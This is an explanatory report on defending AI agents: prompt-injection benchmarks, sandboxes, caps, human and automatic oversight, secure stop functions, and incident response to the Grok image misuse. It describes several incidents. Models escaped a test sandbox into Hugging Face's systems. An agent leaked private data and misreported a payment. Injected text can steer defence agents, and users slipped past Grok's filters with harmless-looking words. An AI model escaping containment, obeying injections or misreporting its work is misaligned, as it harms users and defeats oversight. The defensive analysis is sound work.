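The bank could split the work between an agent that reads applicants' documents and another that holds its records. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an injection in a database that reaches one agent and then spreads to the agent coordinating it. The bank would have to restrict what the document reader can pass on, for instance to a form with only dates and amounts, and would lose any useful information that doesn't fit the form.

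### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can run programs and change files without affecting anything outside it. If the sandbox works, any damage stays inside, and the operator can delete the environment and start again. However, the agent cannot do work that needs the outside world, such as looking up today's exchange rate or submitting a finished form. Each opening the operator adds for such work gives an attacker a possible way out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where injected instructions can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

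A capable agent may also break out of its sandbox. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, described a test in which OpenAI asked several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, to complete a hacking benchmark. To get the solution, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, connected to the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards, and no outsider had hijacked the models. But an attacker who took control of such an agent could use its skills to attack the sandbox from inside.

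### Spending and scope caps

A spending cap limits how much money an agent may pay out, and a scope cap limits how many records, recipients or actions it may handle. Caps differ from the other limits because they assume that some attacks will succeed, and they limit the loss:

largest loss = limit per payment × payments per day × days until someone notices

If a bank's agent can make at most ten payments a day of up to €200 each, and an attack goes unnoticed for three days, the attacker can take at most €6,000. The same limits stop the agent from paying a genuine €5,000 invoice or making more than ten payments on a busy day.

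A spending cap limits how much an agent pays, but not what information it sends with the payment. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents, describes a forged bill for 0.01 with an instruction to include the user's favourite food, which the agent can find in the transaction history, in the payment reference. The agent paid and told the user it had settled the bill. No plausible spending cap would have stopped such a small payment, yet it sent private information to the attacker. A rule that the agent may pay only accounts the user has already approved would have stopped it, but would also have blocked the first bill from any new supplier.

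### What the limits cost in tests

Ma and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off on 57 simulated tasks in banking, workplace chat and travel, which they combined with attackers' goals to make 389 attack cases. Their attacker is an AI model that writes an injection, learns only how often it succeeded, and tries again for six rounds. Most earlier tests used fixed injections, which make defences look stronger than they are. PIGuard, a filter that deletes suspicious sentences, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but only 72 per cent of the adapted ones.

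Several of the defences limit the agent's actions. Progent applies least privilege by using a second model to derive the permitted tool calls from the user's request. DRIFT plans the steps in advance, and a model judges any departure from the plan. CaMeL separates planning from reading, as described above. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of tasks completed without an attack, tasks completed under adapted attacks, and adapted attacks that succeeded.

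| Model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 / 41.4 / 52.4 | 63.2 / 45.8 / 7.7 | 49.1 / 42.4 / 6.4 | 26.3 / 24.9 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 / 62.2 / 8.7 | 73.7 / 58.4 / 1.5 | 50.9 / 46.8 / 1.0 | 52.6 / 42.2 / 1.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2 / 44.5 / 34.7 | 57.9 / 38.0 / 3.6 | 66.7 / 49.6 / 9.0 | 28.1 / 30.8 / 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 / 77.9 / 16.5 | 78.9 / 73.3 / 4.6 | 59.6 / 50.4 / 2.8 | 38.6 / 44.2 / 0.5 |
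| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2 / 64.0 / 1.8 | 63.2 / 56.3 / 0.5 | 45.6 / 44.7 / 1.5 | 40.4 / 42.4 / 0.5 |

The two task averages weight the tasks differently, and the researchers ran each test only once. As a result, measured success is sometimes slightly higher under attack than without one, and small differences are weak evidence of a real effect.

CaMeL stopped almost all attacks, but it lowered the agents' task completion rate without an attack by 25 to 51 percentage points. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes this loss as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. These results only partly support that. The loss was smaller for GPT-5.4-mini than for the older GPT-4o-mini, but it was largest for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which performed best without a defence.

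Limits can help an agent finish its work during an attack. GPT-4o-mini completed more tasks under attack with Progent than without it. But GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5 completed more under attack with no defence, because they resisted most attacks by themselves. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, Progent prevented about five successful attacks out of 389 but lowered success on ordinary tasks by seven points. That trade-off could be worthwhile for an agent that makes payments but not for one that books restaurants.

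These limits reduce an agent's usefulness much more when it has to change its plan as it works. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark from which Ma and colleagues drew these tasks, require this, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Li, Wen and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require it. Their tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in, so an agent that ignores every outside instruction will fail. Ma and colleagues ran their adapted attacks on the AgentDyn tasks too. The table below shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. ROPE, the last defence in the table, blocks an action if a sensitive value, such as an account number, came from untrusted content.

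| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 37.9% | 59.1% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 12.0% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 15.7% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 33.6% | 2.9% |

Li and colleagues attribute Progent's losses to the difficulty of setting accurate permissions when an agent has many tools. In their tests, CaMeL scored zero on all three measures, so it was secure only because it completed nothing. ROPE preserved most of GPT-4o-mini's task success, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's task success without an attack fell from 36.7 to 25.0 per cent. Some of the researchers who ran these tests also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

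Users can reduce the risk by giving precise instructions. On the first set of tasks, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 32.3 per cent of the time when the user specified everything, as in "change my address to 1234 Maple Street". The rate was 60.5 per cent when the agent had to look up a detail such as an amount, and 79.2 per cent when the user left the agent to decide what to do from the content it read, although this last group had only 24 cases.

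Newer models resist injections much better. VentureBeat cites a February 2026 system card in which attacks on an agent that operates a computer screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic later reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts. These tests differ too much to compare directly.

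This progress weakens the case for limits that remove most of an agent's usefulness, but there is still a case for some limits. Zero successes in 129 independent trials is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 2.3 per cent (3 ÷ 129, a standard approximation for 95 per cent confidence). An attacker can also send the same injection to thousands of agents and needs only a few to follow it.

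### The agencies' guidance

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced the advice on 1 May.

The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The bank's document-collecting agent would not meet this recommendation because it handles payslips, which are sensitive.

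They illustrate the danger with an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's powers, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful system to act for them.

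Most of the other advice puts the limits described above into practice:

- Operators should check permissions at every request and use credentials that expire when the job ends. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions.
- They should isolate high-risk agents and deny agents write access to logs, so that a hijacked agent cannot hide what it did.
- They should use rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks.
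- They should classify actions by likely impact and reversibility. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.
- An uncertain agent should stop and ask a person, so that it fails closed.
- Autonomy should grow in stages as evidence accumulates, and shrink after failures.

The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum standards. It does not specify how many successful attacks are acceptable or how much useful work an operator should give up to prevent them. The agencies acknowledge that methods for testing agents are still developing, and they advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until those methods mature.

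### Defending at machine speed

Attackers have no such reason to wait. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that they build AI models into their operations to scout targets, develop tools and launch attacks at scale. In its July statement, the agency called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. However, defending a network is not a low-risk task, and an agent needs permission to act if it is to respond quickly.

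The main reason to let an agent act without waiting for a person is to avoid delay. If an intruder is copying 1,000 customer records a minute and the engineer on call needs 20 minutes to respond, the intruder will have 20,000 records by then. The rule that justifies strict misuse filters applies here too. If waiting for a person during a real attack would do 200 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm, the agent should respond whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 0.5 per cent. That threshold may be right for blocking one account for an hour. But erasing a server by mistake may do as much harm as waiting, and then the agent should act only if the alarm is more likely real than false.

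This rule treats false alarms as accidents, but an attacker can cause them. Someone who makes 10,000 accounts look compromised could get the bank to lock out those customers. An attacker who knows what triggers the system's alarms could also target customers from one community, so the defence would have a discriminatory effect.

An attacker might also persuade the system to do nothing. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, describes an agent that detects suspicious activity and changes firewall rules or employees' access, and points out that anyone who can influence such an agent's inputs can steer its interpretation. The operator cannot keep untrusted content away from a defence agent, because the agent has to read network traffic and logs, some of which the intruder produces. A line in a log might convince the agent that the intrusion is a scheduled test.

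Dykstra also compares agents with human colleagues, who can answer for their decisions and often admit when they are unsure. An agent sounds about equally confident whether or not it has good grounds, and nobody is responsible for its decisions unless the organisation assigns that responsibility. Agents also work faster than the meetings and audits that organisations use to check human decisions.

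A graded design lets the agent act alone only where someone can easily undo a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends approval points for higher-risk actions and the ability to reverse an agent's actions where necessary. The bank might apply this as follows.

| Response | How to undo it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Make a customer log in again | Nothing to undo | The agent |
| Freeze an account for an hour | The freeze ends by itself | The agent, for up to 50 accounts an hour |
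| Disconnect a server | Staff reconnect it | The agent, for servers on a list agreed in advance, with an immediate alert to staff |
| Cancel every employee's login | Staff restore access over several days | A person |
| Erase a machine | Impossible without a backup | Two people |

With the cap on freezes, an attacker who set off 10,000 false alarms would lock out 50 customers in the first hour instead of 10,000. In a real attack on thousands of accounts, the same cap would leave most of them open until a person raised the cap. The bank has to weigh these two harms when it sets the number, and an attacker who learns it can plan around it.

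Reversing an agent's action does not always reverse its effects. A customer whose account is unlocked after an hour may already have missed a rent payment, and a hospital that reconnects a server may already have postponed an operation. When operators decide what an agent may do alone, they therefore need to consider how an action could affect people before anyone reverses it, and give those people a quick way to report a mistake.

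## Human oversight as a defence and as a target

Leaving the most damaging actions to people protects the fictional bank only if those people would refuse a bad request. Attackers therefore have reason to mislead reviewers, overload them or take over their controls.

### What an overseer needs

To be effective during an attack, an overseer needs information about what the system is about to do, time to consider it, the competence to see that something is wrong, and the authority to refuse or stop it. If any one of these is missing, the others achieve little. A loan officer may notice that a poisoned model has started refusing one community's applicants, but if only head office can switch the model off, the refusals will continue until it does.

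Organisations often take these conditions for granted. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, collected examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

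Competent people can also fail to correct an automated system's errors. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply, even among the most experienced. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had little training on the system and struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes.

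None of these systems was under attack. An attacker can weaken oversight further by sending a harmful request when reviewers are busy and making it look routine.

### The Claude Code experiment

Some of the best evidence on how people review requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode it asks for permission before it acts, while in auto mode a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave the figure as 93 per cent. Anthropic does not explain the difference.

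A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of requests. Testing whether reviewers notice dangerous requests requires showing them some.

Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Because the dangerous commands were planted, one per tester, the study does not measure how often such commands arise in real work.

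The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where the tester and the classifier disagreed, so subtraction gives the other cells.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

In the table, the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so having a person as inattentive as the testers double-check the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

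About 17 per cent of testers who saw the planted command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest.

### How far the comparison goes

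Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer. It reports that business users who adopt auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. It also paid for the experiment and built the classifier that performed better in it. The numbers may still be right, but the set-up may have favoured the classifier. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose database was at risk might have read more carefully.

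The commands were also clearly dangerous as written, so a classifier that mainly reads commands could catch them more easily. Many commands instead do harm through a program they run. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this case in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. They paired each with a task that had the same command but a harmless tool. With auto mode on, 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so this result reflects the method of reading commands more than the quality of Anthropic's model.

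The classifier did worse in Anthropic's tests on real work than the 89 per cent. The earlier article reports that it missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which Claude had really overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

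Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. However, the users were not a random sample, and people may have chosen manual mode for riskier work.

The experiment's baseline is a typical user clicking through prompts. Anthropic wrote in an earlier article that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment supports the conclusion that asking a busy person to approve one command after another gives little protection, but not the broader claim that machines oversee better than people.

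Other evidence supports that narrower conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. Software practitioners' accounts in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect tiredness and deadlines rather than growing trust. An agent that learned from past approvals could therefore misjudge what its user would accept.

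Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. For the people who run those sessions, the alternative to an automatic reviewer is no review.

### Fewer and better questions

Besides asking users to approve single commands, Claude Code can present a plan for the whole task before starting. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. They seem to pay more attention when there are fewer, larger decisions. They can also judge what a plan is meant to do, whereas a single command may be one obscure step out of a hundred.

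But a person may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it seems unsafe. The 39 per cent shows that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with a danger planted in the plan. Approving a plan also offers no protection against instructions that the agent reads after it starts work, unless software holds the agent to the plan.

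*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists further options, such as letting people edit a proposed action or redirect an agent mid-task, and warning them about irreversible steps. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. These users have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole, which may be a better use of their attention.

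The content of the permission request matters too. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested requests like this one on 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged twelve requests, half of them dangerous.

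| What the screen showed | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

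Showing more information helped. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people let through almost a quarter of the dangerous requests. That screen also doubled the time per decision, so someone who handles 100 requests a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27.

These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, who approved 86 per cent of the planted commands. The volunteers probably did better because judging requests was their whole task, they had only twelve to judge, and half were dangerous. In real work, where almost every request is harmless, the same screens would probably help less.

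Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens as requests pile up. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action after reviewing ℓ others is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to that point, 60 per cent after 45 reviews and only 20 per cent from 65 onwards. Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions chosen to be hard to judge, using an AI model to decide which ones a person should see. When the reviewer saw 64 per cent of the actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw all of them, 57 per cent did.

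Turan assumed this curve instead of measuring it, and it is generous because it starts with a perfect reviewer. Anthropic's testers caught only 17 per cent even early in a session. The lesson about the number of requests is still useful to the bank, because each routine request uses up attention that the reviewer may need later for a dangerous one. An attacker can use up that attention deliberately, so limiting how many requests an agent may make is a security measure as well as a convenience.

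### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer doesn't tire, but an attacker may be able to mislead it. Anthropic therefore shows its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. A hijacked agent cannot use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach the classifier directly.

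The classifier also has to balance missed dangers against false alarms. In Anthropic's tests, a fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed about 7 per cent of real oversteps. Adding a slower second stage that rechecks flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Anthropic accepted this trade-off to have far fewer interruptions. That may suit most programming, but a bank that moves money might prefer the stricter first stage.

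Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, reduces both kinds of error. It runs each command in a sandbox and records its changes to files and the connections it attempts. A language model compares those effects with the user's request, and Caper undoes the command if the model rejects it. When Caper replaced the auto mode classifier inside Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent. In a separate test, the same reviewing model blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins without information about the effects, and 1.0 per cent with it.

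The check works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox, because nobody can undo effects outside it, such as a sent email. Wu and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt, for instance by writing a program that does nothing harmful until it leaves the sandbox.

Auto mode spread quickly, and by 12 November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no one is present to ask, the program stops.

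Under this arrangement, people rarely have to step in, which should help them pay attention. But they receive the most suspicious sessions through the same kind of prompt that Anthropic's testers usually approved. When handing over a session, it would be better to tell the user that the classifier has blocked several attempts, show what those attempts had in common, and suggest ending the session.

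An automatic reviewer can take over repetitive checking, but people still have to write its rules, review a sample of its decisions and answer to those it harms. A second model alone would not meet the AI Act's requirement of human oversight.

### Oversight as an attack surface

In September 2025, staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and academic researchers argued in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) that oversight gives attackers a new target. They point out that people who can correct or stop an AI system need more power over it than its ordinary users have. An attacker who takes over an overseer's account gains that power, and the system's records will show the attacker's actions under the overseer's name. Overseers may also need to see sensitive information, such as a patient's scans, so their accounts are worth stealing for the data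 alone.

Ditz and colleagues use four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: knowledge of the system, the power to intervene, control over one's own actions, and the right intentions. An attack can remove any of them. The first two overlap with the needs described above. The last two matter especially when someone is working against the overseer, because a person acting under threat or for a bribe may lack one of them despite having all the information, time and skill they need.

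| Condition | How an attack can remove it | Protective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Tampering with the model or with what the overseer sees | Records of the system's components and training data, simulated attacks |
| Power to intervene | Cutting the overseer's connection, or giving the AI system equal powers | Filtering of network traffic, intrusion detection, simulated attacks |
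| Control over one's own actions | Using a stolen account, or threats | Encryption, training against manipulation, a safe way to report pressure |
| Right intentions | Bribery, or placing an accomplice on the team | Rules on conflicts of interest, anti-bribery training |

Ditz and colleagues reached these results by applying a standard security checklist to a general model of oversight. They do not estimate how likely each attack is, and they describe their measures as a minimum. They make the strong point that an organisation should protect its overseers' accounts and connections at least as well as the AI system itself. This is not an argument against oversight, since any safeguard gives attackers something to aim at.

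Most of their measures protect equipment and accounts, and would do little for a reviewer who is misled while using a secure computer. In an experiment with 303 people reported in *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 8.6 per cent noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them, and experts were sometimes easier to deceive than others.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) pays more attention to the reviewer's working conditions. It suggests a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during reviews, rest after demanding decisions and rotation between tasks. It also suggests planting harmless test cases to keep reviewers alert, and recording their responses.

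The bank can also use planted cases to measure whether human oversight holds under attack. Q can be the share of planted dangerous requests that reviewers stop, and the bank can set a floor of, say, 80 per cent. If reviewers stop 36 of 40 planted requests in a month, Q is 90 per cent, give or take about 9 points. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop about five of the 40.

The checklist also recommends hiding sensitive data that a reviewer does not need. This limits what an attacker can learn from a stolen account, but loan officers who cannot see applicants' ethnicity depend on authorised staff to tell them if the approval gap between ethnic groups widens.

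### A stop function that attackers cannot use

A stop function can fail because authorised staff cannot reach it in time or because someone unauthorised uses it. An attacker might want to stop the bank's fraud detection, or to prevent anyone from stopping a hijacked agent. Making the function easier to use reduces the risk of delay but tends to increase the risk of unauthorised use.

The number of people required for human oversight affects both its availability and its security. Suppose each authorised employee can respond within five minutes 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of controlling any one employee's account. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each employee's availability and security are independent of the others'.

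| Who must give the order | Staff can stop the system in time | An attacker can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 90% | 1% |
| Either of two people | 99% | 2% |
| Both of two people | 81% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three people | 97% | 0.03% |

Requiring two people to give the order together keeps attackers out, but almost one time in five the bank cannot give the order when it needs to. Letting any two of three people give it does well on both counts. The advantage shrinks if one attack can reach all three, for example if they log in through the same service, so the bank should not let their accounts depend on a single system.

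The best rule also depends on what the order does. If pausing an agent only delays letters, the bank can let any one of several people do it and require two to restart it. An attacker with one stolen account could then delay letters but could not restart a hijacked agent. Switching off human review is more dangerous than pausing an agent, so it should need at least two people, even in an emergency.

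When two people must approve a risky action, either can refuse it. If each reviewer independently catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, two of them catch about 25 per cent. That is still poor, and the rate may be lower in practice if each relies on the other to read carefully. The EDPS recommends that reviewers of high-stakes decisions work independently and that organisations record how often they disagree. If two reviewers never disagree over hundreds of cases, one of them may not be reading the cases.

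The channel that carries an order or an approval matters as much as the number of people involved. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if a hijacked agent could not have produced it and if the approval covers exactly the action that follows. EU payment rules already work this way, since the code a customer enters to approve an online payment is valid only for the amount and payee shown.

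A "yes" typed in the agent's own chat is not reliable approval, because a hijacked agent may control the chat. Sending the approval request to the user's phone does not solve the problem if the agent writes the text, since the user then approves the agent's description of the action. Kodathala and colleagues prefer an approval screen that separate software generates from the exact action, with the agent's explanation clearly marked as untrusted.

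Kodathala and colleagues compared these designs using simulated reviewers. When the agent falsely described its action, attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time if the reviewer saw only that description and 3 per cent if the trusted software wrote the screen. Fifteen language models acting as reviewers also did better with the trusted screen, catching 98 per cent of attacks instead of 30 per cent. They refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, but the researchers attribute most of those refusals to a flaw in their test material.

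A second device added no measurable protection beyond a trusted screen on the same computer. That result comes from attacks on the agent, so a second device such as a phone could still help if an attacker controlled the whole computer. Floods of requests still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time against the best design. The experiments involved no real people, so they show which designs an attacker can bypass but not how carefully people would read the screen.

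The bank can apply the same reasoning to its stop function. The stop order should go through a channel that the agent cannot read, imitate or block, and software outside the agent should carry it out, for example by cancelling the agent's access to accounts. Asking the model to stop is not enough, because a hijacked model may ignore the request.

The connection between an AI agent and its overseers is a weak point. If the agent pauses whenever it loses contact, an attacker can stop it by cutting the connection, and if it carries on, the same attack leaves it unsupervised. As a compromise, the agent can continue for a limited time, taking only actions that staff can easily undo. A second connection through a different network makes this attack harder.

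Overseers also have to be willing to use the function. Someone who expects blame for a false alarm, but none for an attack that nobody could have foreseen, will wait too long. The EDPS checklist calls for a formal right to halt the whole system over a suspected fault without reprisals, and for organisations to measure how quickly operators react. The bank can practise halting the system and measure reaction times in regular drills, in which staff stop and restart a copy of the system, so that nobody uses the controls for the first time during an attack.

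## Responding to an attack: stop, restrict or keep running

Staff who can stop an AI system during an attack still have to decide whether they should. A shutdown protects the people the system might harm, but it cuts off everyone who relies on it. Milder responses each leave some objectives unprotected.

### Six responses

| Response | What it protects | What it harms | If the response misses part of the attack |
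|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the system down | Security, personal data, and anyone whom further decisions would harm | Availability, and the people who need the service | Fails closed, because nothing runs |
| Return to an earlier model | Integrity, and non-discrimination if the earlier model is clean | Security, if the earlier model lacks later repairs | Fails open, because the earlier model may be tainted too |
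| Switch off one feature | The people whom that feature harms | Users of the feature | Fails closed for the feature and open for the rest |
| Tighten the filters | People whom misuse would harm | Non-discrimination, since stricter filters can block some groups' harmless requests more than others' | Fails open, because whatever the filter misses gets through |
| Restrict who may use the system | Security, and the ability to trace misuse | Equal access, and data protection if users must prove who they are | Fails closed for those shut out and open for everyone else |
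| Keep running under closer watch | Availability, and evidence about the attacker | Data protection, since staff read more, and anyone harmed in the meantime | Fails open |

Returning safely to an earlier model depends on knowing when the attack began. Suppose the fictional bank retrains its loan model every month, the tampered records arrived in March and staff notice the widened approval gap in June. Every model since March is poisoned, so the bank has to go back to February's and lose every repair made since. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022), which borrows methods from information security, recommends looking first at what changed since the system last worked acceptably, then checking whether the previous version would have caused the same harm. The bank can check this by running recent applications through February's model. This would also identify the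 130 applicants who lost their loans, so the bank could contact them.

Keeping the system running can be reasonable when the damage is small and investigators want to learn more about the attacker, who may disappear as soon as they notice a response. But the people harmed in the meantime haven't agreed to be part of the investigation.

An operator can also combine responses by relaxing or tightening restrictions over time. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 and relaxed the restrictions later. xAI started with loose restrictions on Grok's image tool and then tightened them.

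### Grok's image tool

When the misuse began, people could use Grok by tagging the @Grok account on X, which replied in public, through a private chatbot on X, or through xAI's separate app and website. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button to images on X that let users edit them with Grok, including photos that other people had posted. Users were soon undressing real women and children in images, and some got past the filters with harmless-looking words such as "floss".

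X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they began investigating on 28 December. They introduced their first technical restrictions eleven days later, on 8 January, according to the Commissioner's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). xAI had responded faster when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, stopping the chatbot's written replies on X within about 16 hours.

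The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 of children. That is roughly 270,000 a day, almost all made after the companies knew about the problem and before they restricted the tool. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the result up to the 4.6 million that Grok made. The group counted people in swimwear and did not look at the prompts, so the total includes pictures of invented people. The New York Times (2026) estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Even on that lower estimate, each day of delay added well over 100,000 images.

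The restrictions then arrived in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Who kept access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying subscribers can make images through the @Grok account, and xAI blocks that account from sexualising identifiable people | Paying subscribers on X, and everyone on the separate app |
| 14 January | xAI says it has extended the block to the private chatbot and the app, for paying users too; X also blocks bikini and underwear images of real people in places where they are illegal | Testers could still edit images the next day |
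| By June | Non-paying users of the app lose its main image and video tool and face limits in its chat | Paying users, subject to the filters |
| By October | People with UK internet addresses can no longer make or view pornographic content with the app's image technology | Users elsewhere |

The first step, a paywall, protected the victims badly. Nolan (2026) reported it in Fortune on 9 January, the day Grok announced it. A paywall can make users easier to trace, because subscribers have given a name and a credit card, but this helps only if the company acts on it. TechSpot noted that non-paying users could still make images on the separate app. Because the app did not post its images publicly, the paywall also reduced public embarrassment more than harm.

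The January measures had some effect. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it sampled from late December and early January, and in close to 10 per cent of those from 13 and 14 January. X later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut unwanted sexual content by about half. The commissioner replied that the total before the cut was unclear and that xAI had given no figures for the separate app.

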